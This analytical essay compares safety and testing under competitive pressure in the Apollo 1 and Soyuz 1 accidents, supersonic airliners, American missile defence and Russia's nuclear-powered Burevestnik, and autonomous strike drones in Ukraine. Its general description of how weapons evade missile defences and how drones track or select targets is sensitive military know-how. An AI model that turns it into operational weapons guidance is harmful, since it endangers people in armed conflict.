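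NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* describes a spacecraft that reached Florida unfinished. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered it with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out, and issued another 623 after delivery. The unit that controlled the cabin's air and temperature went back to the factory twice. Coolant leaked or spilled on six recorded occasions. The evening before the rehearsal, the test crew received 209 pages of revised procedures.

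The latest test results were nevertheless reassuring. In the final crewed altitude-chamber test, every system worked normally and the backup crew was satisfied. Technicians had also filled the cabin four times with pure oxygen at above normal air pressure, for a total of more than six hours, without a fire.

On 27 January the cabin again held pure oxygen, at 16.7 pounds per square inch, and a lot of flammable material. The board thought an electric arc near the floor had probably started the fire, but never identified the source for certain. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open it.

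Nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because NASA normally kept that label for tests involving things like fuel, explosives or altitude chambers. No fire or medical team was standing by. Time quoted Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board, as saying, "We overlooked the possibility of a spacecraft fire." In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed complacency after years of success with pure oxygen in earlier spacecraft. NASA had even paid for research into oxygen fires.

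The missing test was a full-scale fire in a mock-up cabin. Investigators ran one after the accident, and it closely reproduced the real fire. They also found that laboratory tests on small samples could be misleading.

The race explains NASA's deadline better than it explains the fire. The unfinished work and late procedures suggest haste, but the board found that the revised procedures did not contribute to the accident. Managers did not see the danger, so they do not seem to have knowingly put the schedule ahead of a fire test. The board concluded that the Apollo team had been so absorbed in the hard problems of space travel that it neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". A deadline can lead to such neglect even when no one decides to take a risk.

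After the fire, NASA severely restricted flammable materials in the cabin, developed a quick-opening hatch and classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. It also set up a flight safety office independent of the managers who ran the flights. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire, but NASA still met Kennedy's deadline by landing on the Moon in July 1969. The delay might have done NASA more harm if the Soviet programme had been going well.

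### Soyuz and its automatic controls

Soviet leaders hoped to regain the initiative with Soyuz, a spacecraft their engineers had conceived in the early 1960s without copying Apollo. It relied much more on automation than Soviet pilots wanted. Two Soyuz craft were supposed to find each other by radar and dock even with nobody on board. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts, complained in his diary that he had been waiting more than four years for the first launch because industry had "overautomated" the spacecraft. *Challenge to Apollo*, NASA's history of the Soviet programme, quotes the diary and describes three uncrewed tests, all of which failed.

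| Test | What went wrong | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-133, 28 November 1966 | The thrusters for docking and steering lost nearly all their propellant within 15 minutes | The capsule overshot Soviet territory on its return, and its self-destruct charge blew it up |
| Launch attempt, 14 December 1966 | The engines shut down on the pad, and the escape rocket fired 27 minutes later | Explosions destroyed the launch pad and killed one man |
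| Kosmos-140, 7 February 1967 | The spacecraft could not turn its solar panels to the Sun and used up its main steering propellant | The capsule landed on the frozen Aral Sea with a hole in its base, then sank |

In December an automatic safety device caused the explosion. Gyroscopes were set to fire the escape rocket if the booster tilted by more than seven degrees, and they kept working after controllers had cut the booster's power. As workers moved a support frame back into place, it nudged and tilted the booster. The escape rocket fired, and its exhaust ignited the spacecraft's propellant. Engineers had tested the escape system only three days earlier, but with empty tanks, so they did not discover the danger.

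These failures gave the Soviet Union an argument for sending a pilot instead of flying another uncrewed test. Most members of the State Commission, which supervised the flights, thought a cosmonaut could have used the manual controls to deal with the faults on Kosmos-140. Many had said the same about Kosmos-133. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, Kamanin took satisfaction in watching controllers struggle with the empty craft, because it showed why a pilot mattered. But no pilot could have closed the hole in Kosmos-140. The hole would have killed a crew, because Soyuz cosmonauts did not wear spacesuits on the way down.

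The design bureau reinforced the heat shield and, in February and March 1967, asked the specialists whether the next Soyuz should carry people. Most said yes, but Ivan Prudnikov, a department head at the bureau, objected that nobody had tested the new heat shield enough. Two generals also opposed the launch at different stages, and majorities overruled all three.

The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on diaries and mission transcripts, attributes the decision to launch Komarov mainly to the American lead and to pressure from the party leadership. May Day was approaching and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and another uncrewed flight would have done little to mark either. In March, about six weeks before the launch, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo astronauts and that his own country was in no such hurry.

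The pressure came from officials and also from Vladimir Komarov, the cosmonaut chosen for the flight. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, complained in 1990 that ignorant officials had constantly rushed his engineers. He denied that this had led to errors and said that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being sure of his own system, but he had a reputation to defend. Mishin's notes from the time record Komarov pressing for crewed missions as soon as possible.

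### The flight of Soyuz 1

Komarov was to go up alone in Soyuz 1, and three more cosmonauts were to follow the next day in Soyuz 2. The two craft would dock, and two of the newcomers would climb across to join Komarov. Less than a week before the launch, the planners were still arguing over how much of the docking to automate. Mishin wanted it fully automatic, while Komarov wanted to take over once the radar had brought the craft within 200 to 300 metres of each other. The chief designers settled on an automatic approach followed by a manual docking.

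After Soyuz 1 reached orbit on 23 April, one of its two solar panels failed to open, which left it short of power. A sensor for finding the Sun and stars had fogged over. A second system, which used charged particles to sense the craft's direction, failed when thruster exhaust disturbed its sensors. One of its designers had worried about this before Kosmos-140 came down, but the system had worked that time. Controllers cancelled Soyuz 2 and told Komarov to prepare to land.

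The first attempt failed because the particle sensors could not determine the craft's orientation as it passed through the Earth's shadow. The control system correctly blocked the engine from firing in an unknown direction. Komarov then used a procedure he had never trained for. He lined the craft up by eye against the Earth's horizon, let gyroscopes hold it steady in the dark, and corrected it by hand when he came back into daylight. The second attempt worked. The Space Review quotes him reporting calmly that the engine had fired for 146 seconds and that all was normal.

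So those who argued for a pilot were right about steering, but Komarov's skill could not help him when the parachutes failed. A small drogue parachute should have pulled out the main one. The official inquiry concluded that cabin air pressure had squeezed the main parachute's container, which was open to the thin air outside, and jammed the parachute in place. The reserve then tangled with the drogue. Soyuz 1 hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour, killing Komarov.

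None of the earlier flights had revealed this fault. Kosmos-133 blew up before it could land, the December craft never reached space, and the hole in Kosmos-140 let the air pressure equalise. At least four drop tests had succeeded, but that was weak evidence, because a parachute that jammed half the time would still pass four tests in a row once in 16 attempts. An uncrewed flight that returned an intact capsule from orbit would have been a much better test. RussianSpaceWeb's *Planning Soyuz-1 mission* also says that cautious engineering called for another clean flight before anyone went aboard.

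The Space Review also gives an unofficial explanation that circulated among the engineers. When workers baked the protective coating onto the capsule, they left out a step that would have shielded the inside of the parachute compartment, which left its walls rough and sticky. Some factory staff later denied this. Poor workmanship is at least plausible, because RussianSpaceWeb reports that in December 1966 the head of the production plant admitted assembly mistakes on three Soyuz craft, including the one Komarov later flew.

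Soyuz 2 probably had the same fault under either explanation, so the failures that ruined Komarov's mission in orbit may have saved the three cosmonauts who were due to follow him.

Engineers gave the parachute a larger, conical container with polished walls, added a separate emergency release for the drogue, and began photographing the packing. The chief parachute designer lost his job after two more test failures. Soviet crews did not fly again until October 1968, the same month as the first Apollo crew. Soyuz later became one of the most dependable crewed spacecraft.

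Both programmes had long lists of known faults, but people died from dangers that nobody had recognised. Even the engineers and generals who opposed the Soyuz launch never suspected the parachute. Fixing a list of known defects therefore cannot replace testing the whole system in realistic conditions. Soyuz 1 is the stronger example of race dynamics, because the Soviet Union, which was behind, had already seen three tests fail and still chose to skip a fourth.

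### How many defects did the engineers report?

Popular accounts say that engineers reported 203 defects to Soviet leaders before the launch. IFLScience links the figure to *Starman*, a book by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. The book's new claims about the flight come from a single source, the former KGB officer Venyamin Russayev. Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* reports that historians could not establish who he was. A journalist who had publicised the book said its authors might never have spoken to Russayev.

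The best documented number is about half as large. On 14 April, nine days before the launch, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in Soyuz 1 and Soyuz 2 combined to the State Commission, according to The Space Review. Later that day, Mishin telephoned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the party secretary for the defence industry, Dmitry Ustinov. Ustinov sounded anxious, but this does not prove that either man received the list.

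According to the same book, Komarov cried with rage as he fell, and the Soviet premier wept while speaking to him over a video link. In Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, the historian Asif Siddiqi rejected the story about the premier, pointing out that no such link existed and that the two never spoke. Nobody could have heard Komarov as he fell, because the antenna he needed was in the lines of the parachute that never opened.

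### Concorde and the Tu-144

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. The Soviet government ordered its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, the following July and scheduled its first flight for 1966. The Tupolev design bureau missed that date, but the Tu-144 still flew two months before Concorde.

| | Tu-144 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | 31 December 1968 | 2 March 1969 |
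| Test flying before passenger service | Under 800 hours | About 5,000 hours |
| First passenger service | November 1977 | January 1976 |
| Last passenger service | June 1978 | October 2003 |

The two aircraft looked so alike that Western journalists called the Soviet one "Concordski", and there is good evidence of spying. In 1965 French police arrested the head of the Paris office of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, with Concorde documents in his possession. Calder Walton, a historian at Harvard, has found KGB papers indicating that a British airline engineer passed on about 90,000 pages of classified documents in the 1970s. Those documents could have helped with later versions, but they came too late to shape the prototype, which flew in 1968.

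Soviet engineers also did much of their own work. They tested a small version of the wing on a converted MiG-21 fighter. The airliner's prototype had its four engines side by side under the body, while Concorde had them in two separate pairs. The production model had its engines farther apart and added a pair of small retractable wings behind the cockpit, which Concorde never had. Any team designing an airliner to fly at twice the speed of sound and land on an ordinary runway was likely to arrive at a similar shape.

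The parts that gave the Tu-144 the most trouble were harder to copy from a photograph. Concorde had sophisticated automatic controls for its engines and air intakes, and it could cruise at twice the speed of sound without afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust. The first production Tu-144s needed afterburners throughout the cruise, which shortened their range and made the cabin extremely noisy. In the late 1970s Soviet officials asked Western firms for help with engine controls, and the British government reportedly refused because bombers could use the same technology.

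The Soviet Union gained publicity by flying a supersonic airliner first, but the aircraft was still a prototype. The production model differed so much from it that many of the early test results no longer applied.

On 3 June 1973 a production Tu-144 stalled during a display at the Paris Air Show and broke up as its crew tried to recover. The crash killed all six people on board and eight on the ground. French and Soviet investigators found no technical fault and did not establish a cause. One theory is that the pilot swerved to avoid a French fighter that was photographing the aircraft. Another is that the crew attempted too much in order to outdo Concorde, which had flown earlier. A third is that engineers had altered the automatic stabilising system before the display to allow sharper manoeuvres. This third theory is unproven, but if it is correct, rivalry led the engineers to fly an untested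 change to an automated control.

Aeroflot began carrying mail and freight in the Tu-144 on 26 December 1975, less than four weeks before Concorde's first passenger flights. It waited almost two more years before selling seats, and then flew passengers only between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan. In May 1978 an improved version caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two engineers. Passenger service ended about a week later, after only 55 flights.

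The figure usually given for the Tu-144's unreliability is 226 failures in 181 hours of airline flying, or one every 48 minutes on average. Eighty of these failures happened in the air. The figure comes from a service record that Soviet officials gave Concorde's makers in 1978 when asking for technical help. The officials had little reason to exaggerate the faults to foreigners, and the list may be incomplete. But it covers freight as well as passenger flights, and it mixes small faults with serious ones. Without a count for Concorde made in the same way, the figure cannot show how much less reliable the Tu-144 was.

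The low number of test hours fits the idea that a hurried follower cuts safety, but Aeroflot's caution counts against it. The airline kept passengers off the Tu-144 until long after Concorde had entered service, then withdrew it quickly, and no fare-paying passenger died in one. Concorde was tested for much longer, yet in July 2000 one caught fire on take-off from Paris after running over debris, and 113 people died.

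### The American withdrawal

The United States entered the supersonic race in June 1963, when Kennedy announced a government-backed airliner that would be larger and faster than Concorde. Boeing won the contract. In March 1971, before the company had finished a prototype, both houses of Congress voted to stop funding the project, the Senate by 51 to 46. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Supporters warned that America would lose jobs and its lead in aviation.

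When the United States abandoned its supersonic airliner, Boeing cut thousands of jobs, and engineers lost the chance to build and fly the aircraft. But America kept its lead in airliners, because most airlines wanted cheap seats more than speed, and Boeing already had the 747. Britain and France spent more than £1 billion developing Concorde and never recovered the money. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the two countries' national carriers. The United States still obtained supersonic flight data in the 1990s, when NASA carried out research on a refurbished Soviet Tu-144.

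The United States lost little by withdrawing, partly because a rival's success could not do it much harm. In the formal models' terms, enmity was low, because if Concorde had sold well, American airlines could have bought it and American passengers flown in it. A state that stops developing a weapon cannot count on buying one from the winner, and the winner may use its own to threaten or attack. The state also has to decide with less information. Airlines could study Concorde's range, fuel consumption and noise before they ordered. If the Tu-144 had been a secret bomber, American planners would probably have had to assume that it worked.

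Even so, leaving a weapons race need not be ruinous. In 1961 Kennedy cancelled production of the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, and kept only a research programme. Long-range missiles could already do much of its job, and Soviet air defences had become more dangerous to high-flying aircraft. The United States could still retaliate without the bomber, but a state with no such substitute would have much more to fear from stopping.

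## American missile defence and the Russian weapons built to defeat it

A state can safely give up a bomber if its missiles will still reach their targets. Missile defence puts that in doubt, so in 1972 Washington and Moscow strictly limited it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and ordered interceptors into service by 2004, before engineers had finished testing them. Russia responded by developing weapons designed to get past the American defences, which it announced in 2018. The following year, an accident linked to one of these weapons killed at least five people.

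### From launch to collision

The American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, keeps interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. They are meant to hit a warhead midway through its flight, while it coasts through space. GAO's *Missile Defense* (April 2013) describes the main parts. GAO is the congressional auditor that had criticised NORAD's computers in 1981. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and a command network alerts radars that track the missile. One of these radars is at Thule, where an earlier radar picked up the Moon and set off a false warning of attack. A fire-control computer uses the tracks to draw up a battle plan. A three-stage rocket then carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where it finds the warhead with its own sensors and steers into its path. The kill vehicle carries no explosive, because the collision is violent enough to destroy both.

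Soldiers decide whether to fire, but computers produce the tracks and the plan they see, and nobody steers the kill vehicle after launch. If the soldiers fired on a false alarm, they would waste interceptors and might frighten Russia, whose satellites could see large rockets rising from Alaska. This automation is still much less dangerous than the automatic retaliation that Soviet designers proposed, because firing by mistake would not start a nuclear attack.

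### A deadline ahead of the tests

In 1998 North Korea fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan. American officials feared that it would soon have missiles that could reach the United States, and that deterrence might not work on its leaders. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) reported the official view that several hostile countries had or would soon have missiles able to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Pentagon therefore planned to field a basic system quickly and improve it later. It was hurrying to counter enemy missiles, and no other country was about to field a better defence system.

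The evidence that the interceptor worked was mixed. Prototypes had hit their targets in five of eight attempts since 1999, but one had missed in the most recent attempt, in December 2002. In two further tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left its silo.

The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, was exempt from several of the usual rules for buying weapons. Most large programmes must compare alternative designs, set targets for cost and performance, obtain an independent estimate of lifetime cost and report large increases in unit price. GAO found that the agency had used its freedom to develop, test and produce weapons at the same time, and that the exemptions had made the agency harder to hold to account. In 2004 the agency put five interceptors into silos before it had finished developing and testing them, and committed itself to building an upgraded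 kill vehicle in the same overlapping way.

Haste brought the weapons into service sooner. GAO reported in 2006 that the Missile Defense Agency had fielded its first missile defences ahead of plan, but delivered fewer than it promised and overspent its $6.7 billion goal by about $1 billion. Most of the extra money went on sustaining equipment already in the field.

The upgraded kill vehicle had the most expensive problems. The agency had taken delivery of 12 before the second of two failed tests, in December 2010, made it stop. These were the main tests from the start of 2010:

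| Date | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | First intercept attempt with the upgraded kill vehicle | Missed because of an assembly fault |
| December 2010 | Second attempt with the upgraded version | Missed after vibration disturbed its guidance |
| January 2013 | Redesigned guidance, with no target to hit | Early results were good |
| July 2013 | Original version, in service since 2004 | Kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket |
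| June 2014 | Upgraded version with redesigned guidance | Hit |
| May 2017 | First target with the range of an intercontinental missile | Hit |
| March 2019 | Two interceptors fired at one intercontinental-range target | Hit |
| December 2023 | Kill vehicle released earlier in flight, against a shorter-range target | Hit |

Ground tests could not at first reproduce the fault behind the second failure of 2010, because the test equipment did not recreate flight conditions. Engineers built new equipment and ran more than 50 component tests. GAO put the cost of demonstrating and repairing the upgraded version at more than $1.2 billion, up from about $236 million. That included extra flight tests and work on interceptors already delivered. The original interceptors also needed refits. Defense Industry Daily's *Missile Defense* attributes two other problems to early fielding: differences between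 supposedly identical kill vehicles, and poor construction that eventually closed one Alaskan missile field.

The four hits since 2014 are encouraging, but the Soyuz parachute had also passed four tests before it failed. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020), the Pentagon's own test office had reported for more than a decade that it could not quantify the system's effectiveness, because there had been too few adequate flight and ground tests. One important radar, Cobra Dane in the Aleutian Islands, was upgraded based on simulations that the test office did not find credible. As of 2013, the Pentagon had delayed the flight test of the radar by about five years.

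By 2020 the United States had spent about $53 billion on the system and had 44 interceptors. In August 2019 the agency cancelled another failed kill vehicle. GAO found that it had chosen components with known performance risks and had rejected advice to develop alternatives in parallel because that would take longer. The agency replied that it had actively managed those risks until it was clear the contractor could not overcome them. The next replacement has moved more slowly. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that it had passed two tests by August 2026, after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

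### Was some defence better than none?

Defenders of the 2002 decision argue that even an unreliable interceptor might save a city, and that operating it would teach soldiers and engineers things they couldn't learn on a test range. An enemy with only a few missiles would also have to plan for the possibility of losing them. The military can fire several interceptors at each warhead, which makes a hit much more likely. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting and the chances are independent, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of four will hit.

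This argument is weak because it assumes that the interceptors fail independently. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all four share a hidden fault, like the guidance problem of 2010, that makes every one miss. The chance of stopping the warhead falls to 66 per cent, and no number of extra interceptors can raise it above 70. Only testing can find such a fault. A president who believed the earlier, higher figure might take risks in a crisis that would be unacceptable at the lower one.

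With hindsight, the United States had time for the tests it put off, because North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017, three years after the upgraded kill vehicle first hit a target. In 2012 the agency even took its large sea-based radar out of full operation to save money, and officials told GAO that the threat it was built for had not yet appeared. The early interceptors therefore gave the country little protection that it turned out to need. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2002, and if an attack had been likely soon, the defenders' case for having something in 2004 would be strong, since a 66 per cent chance is still far better than none.

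### Putin's answer

On 1 March 2018, seventeen days before a presidential election, Vladimir Putin announced six new weapons to the Russian parliament. Two of the six, which Cooper lists in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, were nuclear-powered. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a reactor in place of a fuel tank, and Poseidon is an autonomous torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Putin said the new arsenal would make the American missile shield useless, according to DW's *Putin pledges stronger Russia in election run-up* (2018). He blamed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

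The weapons avoid the ground-based interceptors by staying out of space. A reactor gives a missile almost unlimited range, so Burevestnik could fly around radars and approach from an unexpected direction. It could also fly low the whole way, which would use too much fuel in an ordinary missile. *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the Earth's curve hides a low-flying missile from a ground radar until it is about 40 kilometres away, or little more than two minutes' flight. Infrared satellites also struggle to detect its faint heat. Poseidon would approach underwater, where these sensors cannot detect it and the interceptors cannot hit it.

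A copy of the American system could have protected Russian cities, but it would not have helped Russian warheads reach American ones. Evading the defence may also be easier than matching it. However, a follower that chooses a different technology learns little from the leader's tests. Russia could not learn how to fly a reactor safely by studying American interceptor failures.

Russia had taken up an approach that the United States had tried once and abandoned as too dangerous. Project Pluto, the American effort to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile, ran from 1957 to 1964. Its engine ran successfully on the ground, but CSIS reports that the project was cancelled over unresolved safety and environmental problems, including the danger that a test might irradiate populated areas.

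Russia probably did not need either weapon to get through the American defence. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Even if all 44 American interceptors had worked perfectly, they could have stopped fewer than 3 per cent of that number. Putin said in 2001 that Russia could already overcome missile defences and that the American withdrawal did not threaten its security. The CSIS analysts use this to argue that missile defence was not the real cause of the Russian build-up. They also point out that Washington tried to reassure Moscow by accepting a ban on converting missile silos for interceptors.

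Russian planners still had some reason to worry. If the United States struck first and destroyed most of their missiles, a small shield might stop the few that were left. They also had to plan for what the Americans might build next, now that no treaty limited it. And as outsiders, they could not safely assume that the interceptors were as unreliable as GAO's reports suggested. A poorly tested defence can therefore provoke a rival as much as a good one while giving less protection.

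Other motives may have mattered as much. In *Busting the Burevestnik* (2024), Lewis and Eveleth discuss how bureaucratic politics could be driving the development of such an odd weapon. The election could also explain the timing of the speech, but not the programme, since Russia had begun testing Burevestnik about two years earlier.

### The explosion near Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion in the White Sea, near the Nyonoksa missile range, killed five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Two more people, reportedly military personnel, died later, probably of acute radiation sickness, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

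The cause is less certain. Rosatom said its staff had been working on an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled engine, but did not name a weapon. American officials concluded that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a Burevestnik from the seabed after a failed test. The Barents Observer's *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026) also places the explosion on a barge, shortly after a reactor was recovered. This explanation fits the radiation and the victims' employer, but Russia has not published an investigation that would confirm it.

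If that account is right, the accident happened during the cleanup after a test, so it is poor evidence that Russia had skipped one. The test was itself dangerous because it left a reactor in the sea that someone had to retrieve, whereas a conventional missile would have left mostly scrap. The reactor is also thought to draw air straight through its core, so even a successful flight could leave a radioactive trail. Russia has since flown the missile from Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic archipelago it had already used for earlier tests. Testing there puts fewer Russians at risk but moves the danger closer to the waters Russia shares with Norway.

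### Claims, sightings and flights

American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 Burevestnik tests by 2019. The Insider reports that they considered two partly successful, while Nasha Niva (2026), a Belarusian news outlet, describes all 13 as failures. The tests were secret, and Russia has never published a list to check these estimates against. In August 2021, Lewis used satellite radar images to identify preparations for another launch (*Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing*). Putin claimed a successful test in October 2023, but many Western experts remained sceptical (Associated Press, *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says*, 2023).

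The best evidence that Burevestnik works came in October 2025, when Russia's chief of the General Staff reported that the missile had flown for about 15 hours and covered 14,000 kilometres. Norway's military intelligence confirmed that the test took place, but the distance is Russia's figure, and its defence ministry released no film of the flight. Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that he knew of no radiation detected by monitoring networks after flights from Novaya Zemlya, but that this did not rule out a radioactive trail, since detection also depends on the wind.

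Putin then declared the tests complete and ordered preparations for basing the missile, although he acknowledged that much work remained. Some of that work may have started earlier, since Eveleth had found what looked like a deployment site beside a nuclear storage facility north of Moscow in 2024, more than a year before the long flight. A missile that fails most of the time can still succeed once, and Russia seems to have recognised that it needed more than one success. In May 2026 Putin said development was in its final stages, and in August the aircraft and ships that monitor launches gathered around Novaya Zemlya again.

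Much less is known about Poseidon. Putin announced in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had started, but outsiders have little evidence to check this against, because an underwater test is harder to observe than a 15-hour flight. They also don't know how Poseidon would navigate across an ocean or whether the submarine's crew could recall it after launch. Those questions matter more for an autonomous nuclear weapon than its speed or range.

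### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger American missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect against any enemy, including Russia and China. In September 2025 Putin warned that its space-based interceptors could upset the nuclear balance, and he promised a response. Golden Dome gives Russia a new reason to finish the Burevestnik programme, which began almost a decade earlier. The CSIS analysts regard Golden Dome as a reaction to Russian aggression, so each side can present its own weapons as a response to the other's.

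The plan as of late 2026 is more modest than the original order. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has divided the plan into two stages. The first, due in 2028, would mainly connect existing weapons and sensors to stop an attack by a small nuclear power or a surprise strike on the American leadership. The second, due in 2035, would add new technology. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the office on the design.

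Because the first stage uses mostly existing weapons, much of its risk lies in the software that connects them. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes two large tests of that software and of new links between sensors and weapons, one in New Mexico in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the next year and said he wanted to find out where the system fails. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details are scarce. Without more details, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the tests included confusing targets or lost communications. The Pentagon also cut back its independent test office in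 2025.

Space-based interceptors would require more automation than ground-based ones. They would have only three to five minutes after launch to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, and a person approving each shot would have a fraction of that time. Twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, when each team must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile. The Space Force will pay $126 million to every team that succeeds and an extra $40 million to the first. The bonus encourages companies to race each other, as the states already do, but a company must still pass the test to collect it.

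Congress may slow the programme more than any test result. The Pentagon asked for only $398 million in its regular 2027 budget and $17.1 billion through a separate bill, which the Senate majority leader has indicated is unlikely to pass. Senators have proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget and requiring an independent cost estimate. Holmes says the programme is unaffected for now, because it is still spending money from 2025, and the Pentagon still aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028. But the larger tests that Gibson promised depend on the 2027 money. If it arrives late and the deadline does not move, testers will have less time to find faults before the system enters service.

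## Drones that guide themselves in the Russia-Ukraine war

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, engineers have tested new drones in combat and changed them as they go, whereas American missile interceptors can sit in their silos for decades without being fired at an enemy. Both armies now fly drones that can use a camera and a small computer to finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. Drones have become the leading cause of casualties at the front. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) puts their share at under 10 per cent in 2022 and over 70 per cent by 2025.

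### How jamming broke the link

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the radio signals between pilot and drone with noise on the same frequencies. According to the early 2025 CSIS study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, portable Russian jammers cover 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. The video may arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

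Software can solve much of this problem by steering the drone for a short time. A drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses a 300-metre jamming zone in 15 seconds. If the pilot can mark the target from outside the zone, the computer has to steer only for those 15 seconds.

Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. An expert group told Kostiuk and colleagues that the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent during Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, wants machines to replace its soldiers wherever possible. Soldiers can learn to use automatic guidance in a day or less, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

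### Finding the way, following a target and choosing one

People often call all these drones "autonomous", although the software may be doing any of three quite different jobs.

| Job | What a person still decides | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellites | The route and the target | Established, especially on long flights |
| Tracking a chosen target | The exact object to attack | Widespread in the last stage of an attack |
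| Selecting a target | The area or site to attack | Combat trials by both sides |

A drone can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Ukrainian long-range drones need this or a similar method to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. The computer works out the drone's position but does not choose its target. One such drone, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, yet CSIS found that operators still flew most of its final approach by hand.

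The pilot picks a target on the screen, such as a truck, and flips a switch to lock on to it. A red square appears around the truck, and one algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone. Simple trackers follow a patch of contrast in the image. More advanced ones recognise types of object, which helps them follow a target through a cluttered scene. This keeps a human in the loop until the lock, but if jamming then cuts the link, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if a civilian walks into view.

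When software selects the target, an operator sends the drone to an area or a large site, and the computer searches for the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. The drone can then attack an object that no person has seen.

Automatic tracking spread slowly at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A year later, the military website Trench Art described widespread use of automatic guidance in Ukrainian units, and RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reported that Ukraine was using semi-autonomous medium-range drones in large numbers against Russian supply lines. Analysts counted 130 medium-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.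 Pilots still flew most drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight, according to Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026).

Software that selects targets is still experimental, but Russia and Ukraine are testing it in real attacks. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone called the V2U, which could search for and choose targets itself (Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The Institute for the Study of War described what seems to be the same type of drone. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six, and no operator had to approve the strike. Ukraine was running its own trials in Russian-occupied Crimea by the summer of 2026, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

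Ukraine may also have been the first of the two to kill with autonomous drones. *Ukraine* (Toggweiler, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit had used them two years earlier in a "test" that killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck. That makes the headline of *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) hard to accept. Dubow more convincingly attributes Russia's progress to heavy investment in narrow military uses of AI, which need far less computing power and talent than general-purpose AI, where Russia is well behind.

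### Who copied whom

The two sides responded to each other fastest with drones and jammers. In spring 2022 Ukrainian troops used small commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries. FPV drones that could strike targets directly arrived in early 2023. During that year jammers shrank from machines weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier or vehicle could carry. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, each of these responses came within months.

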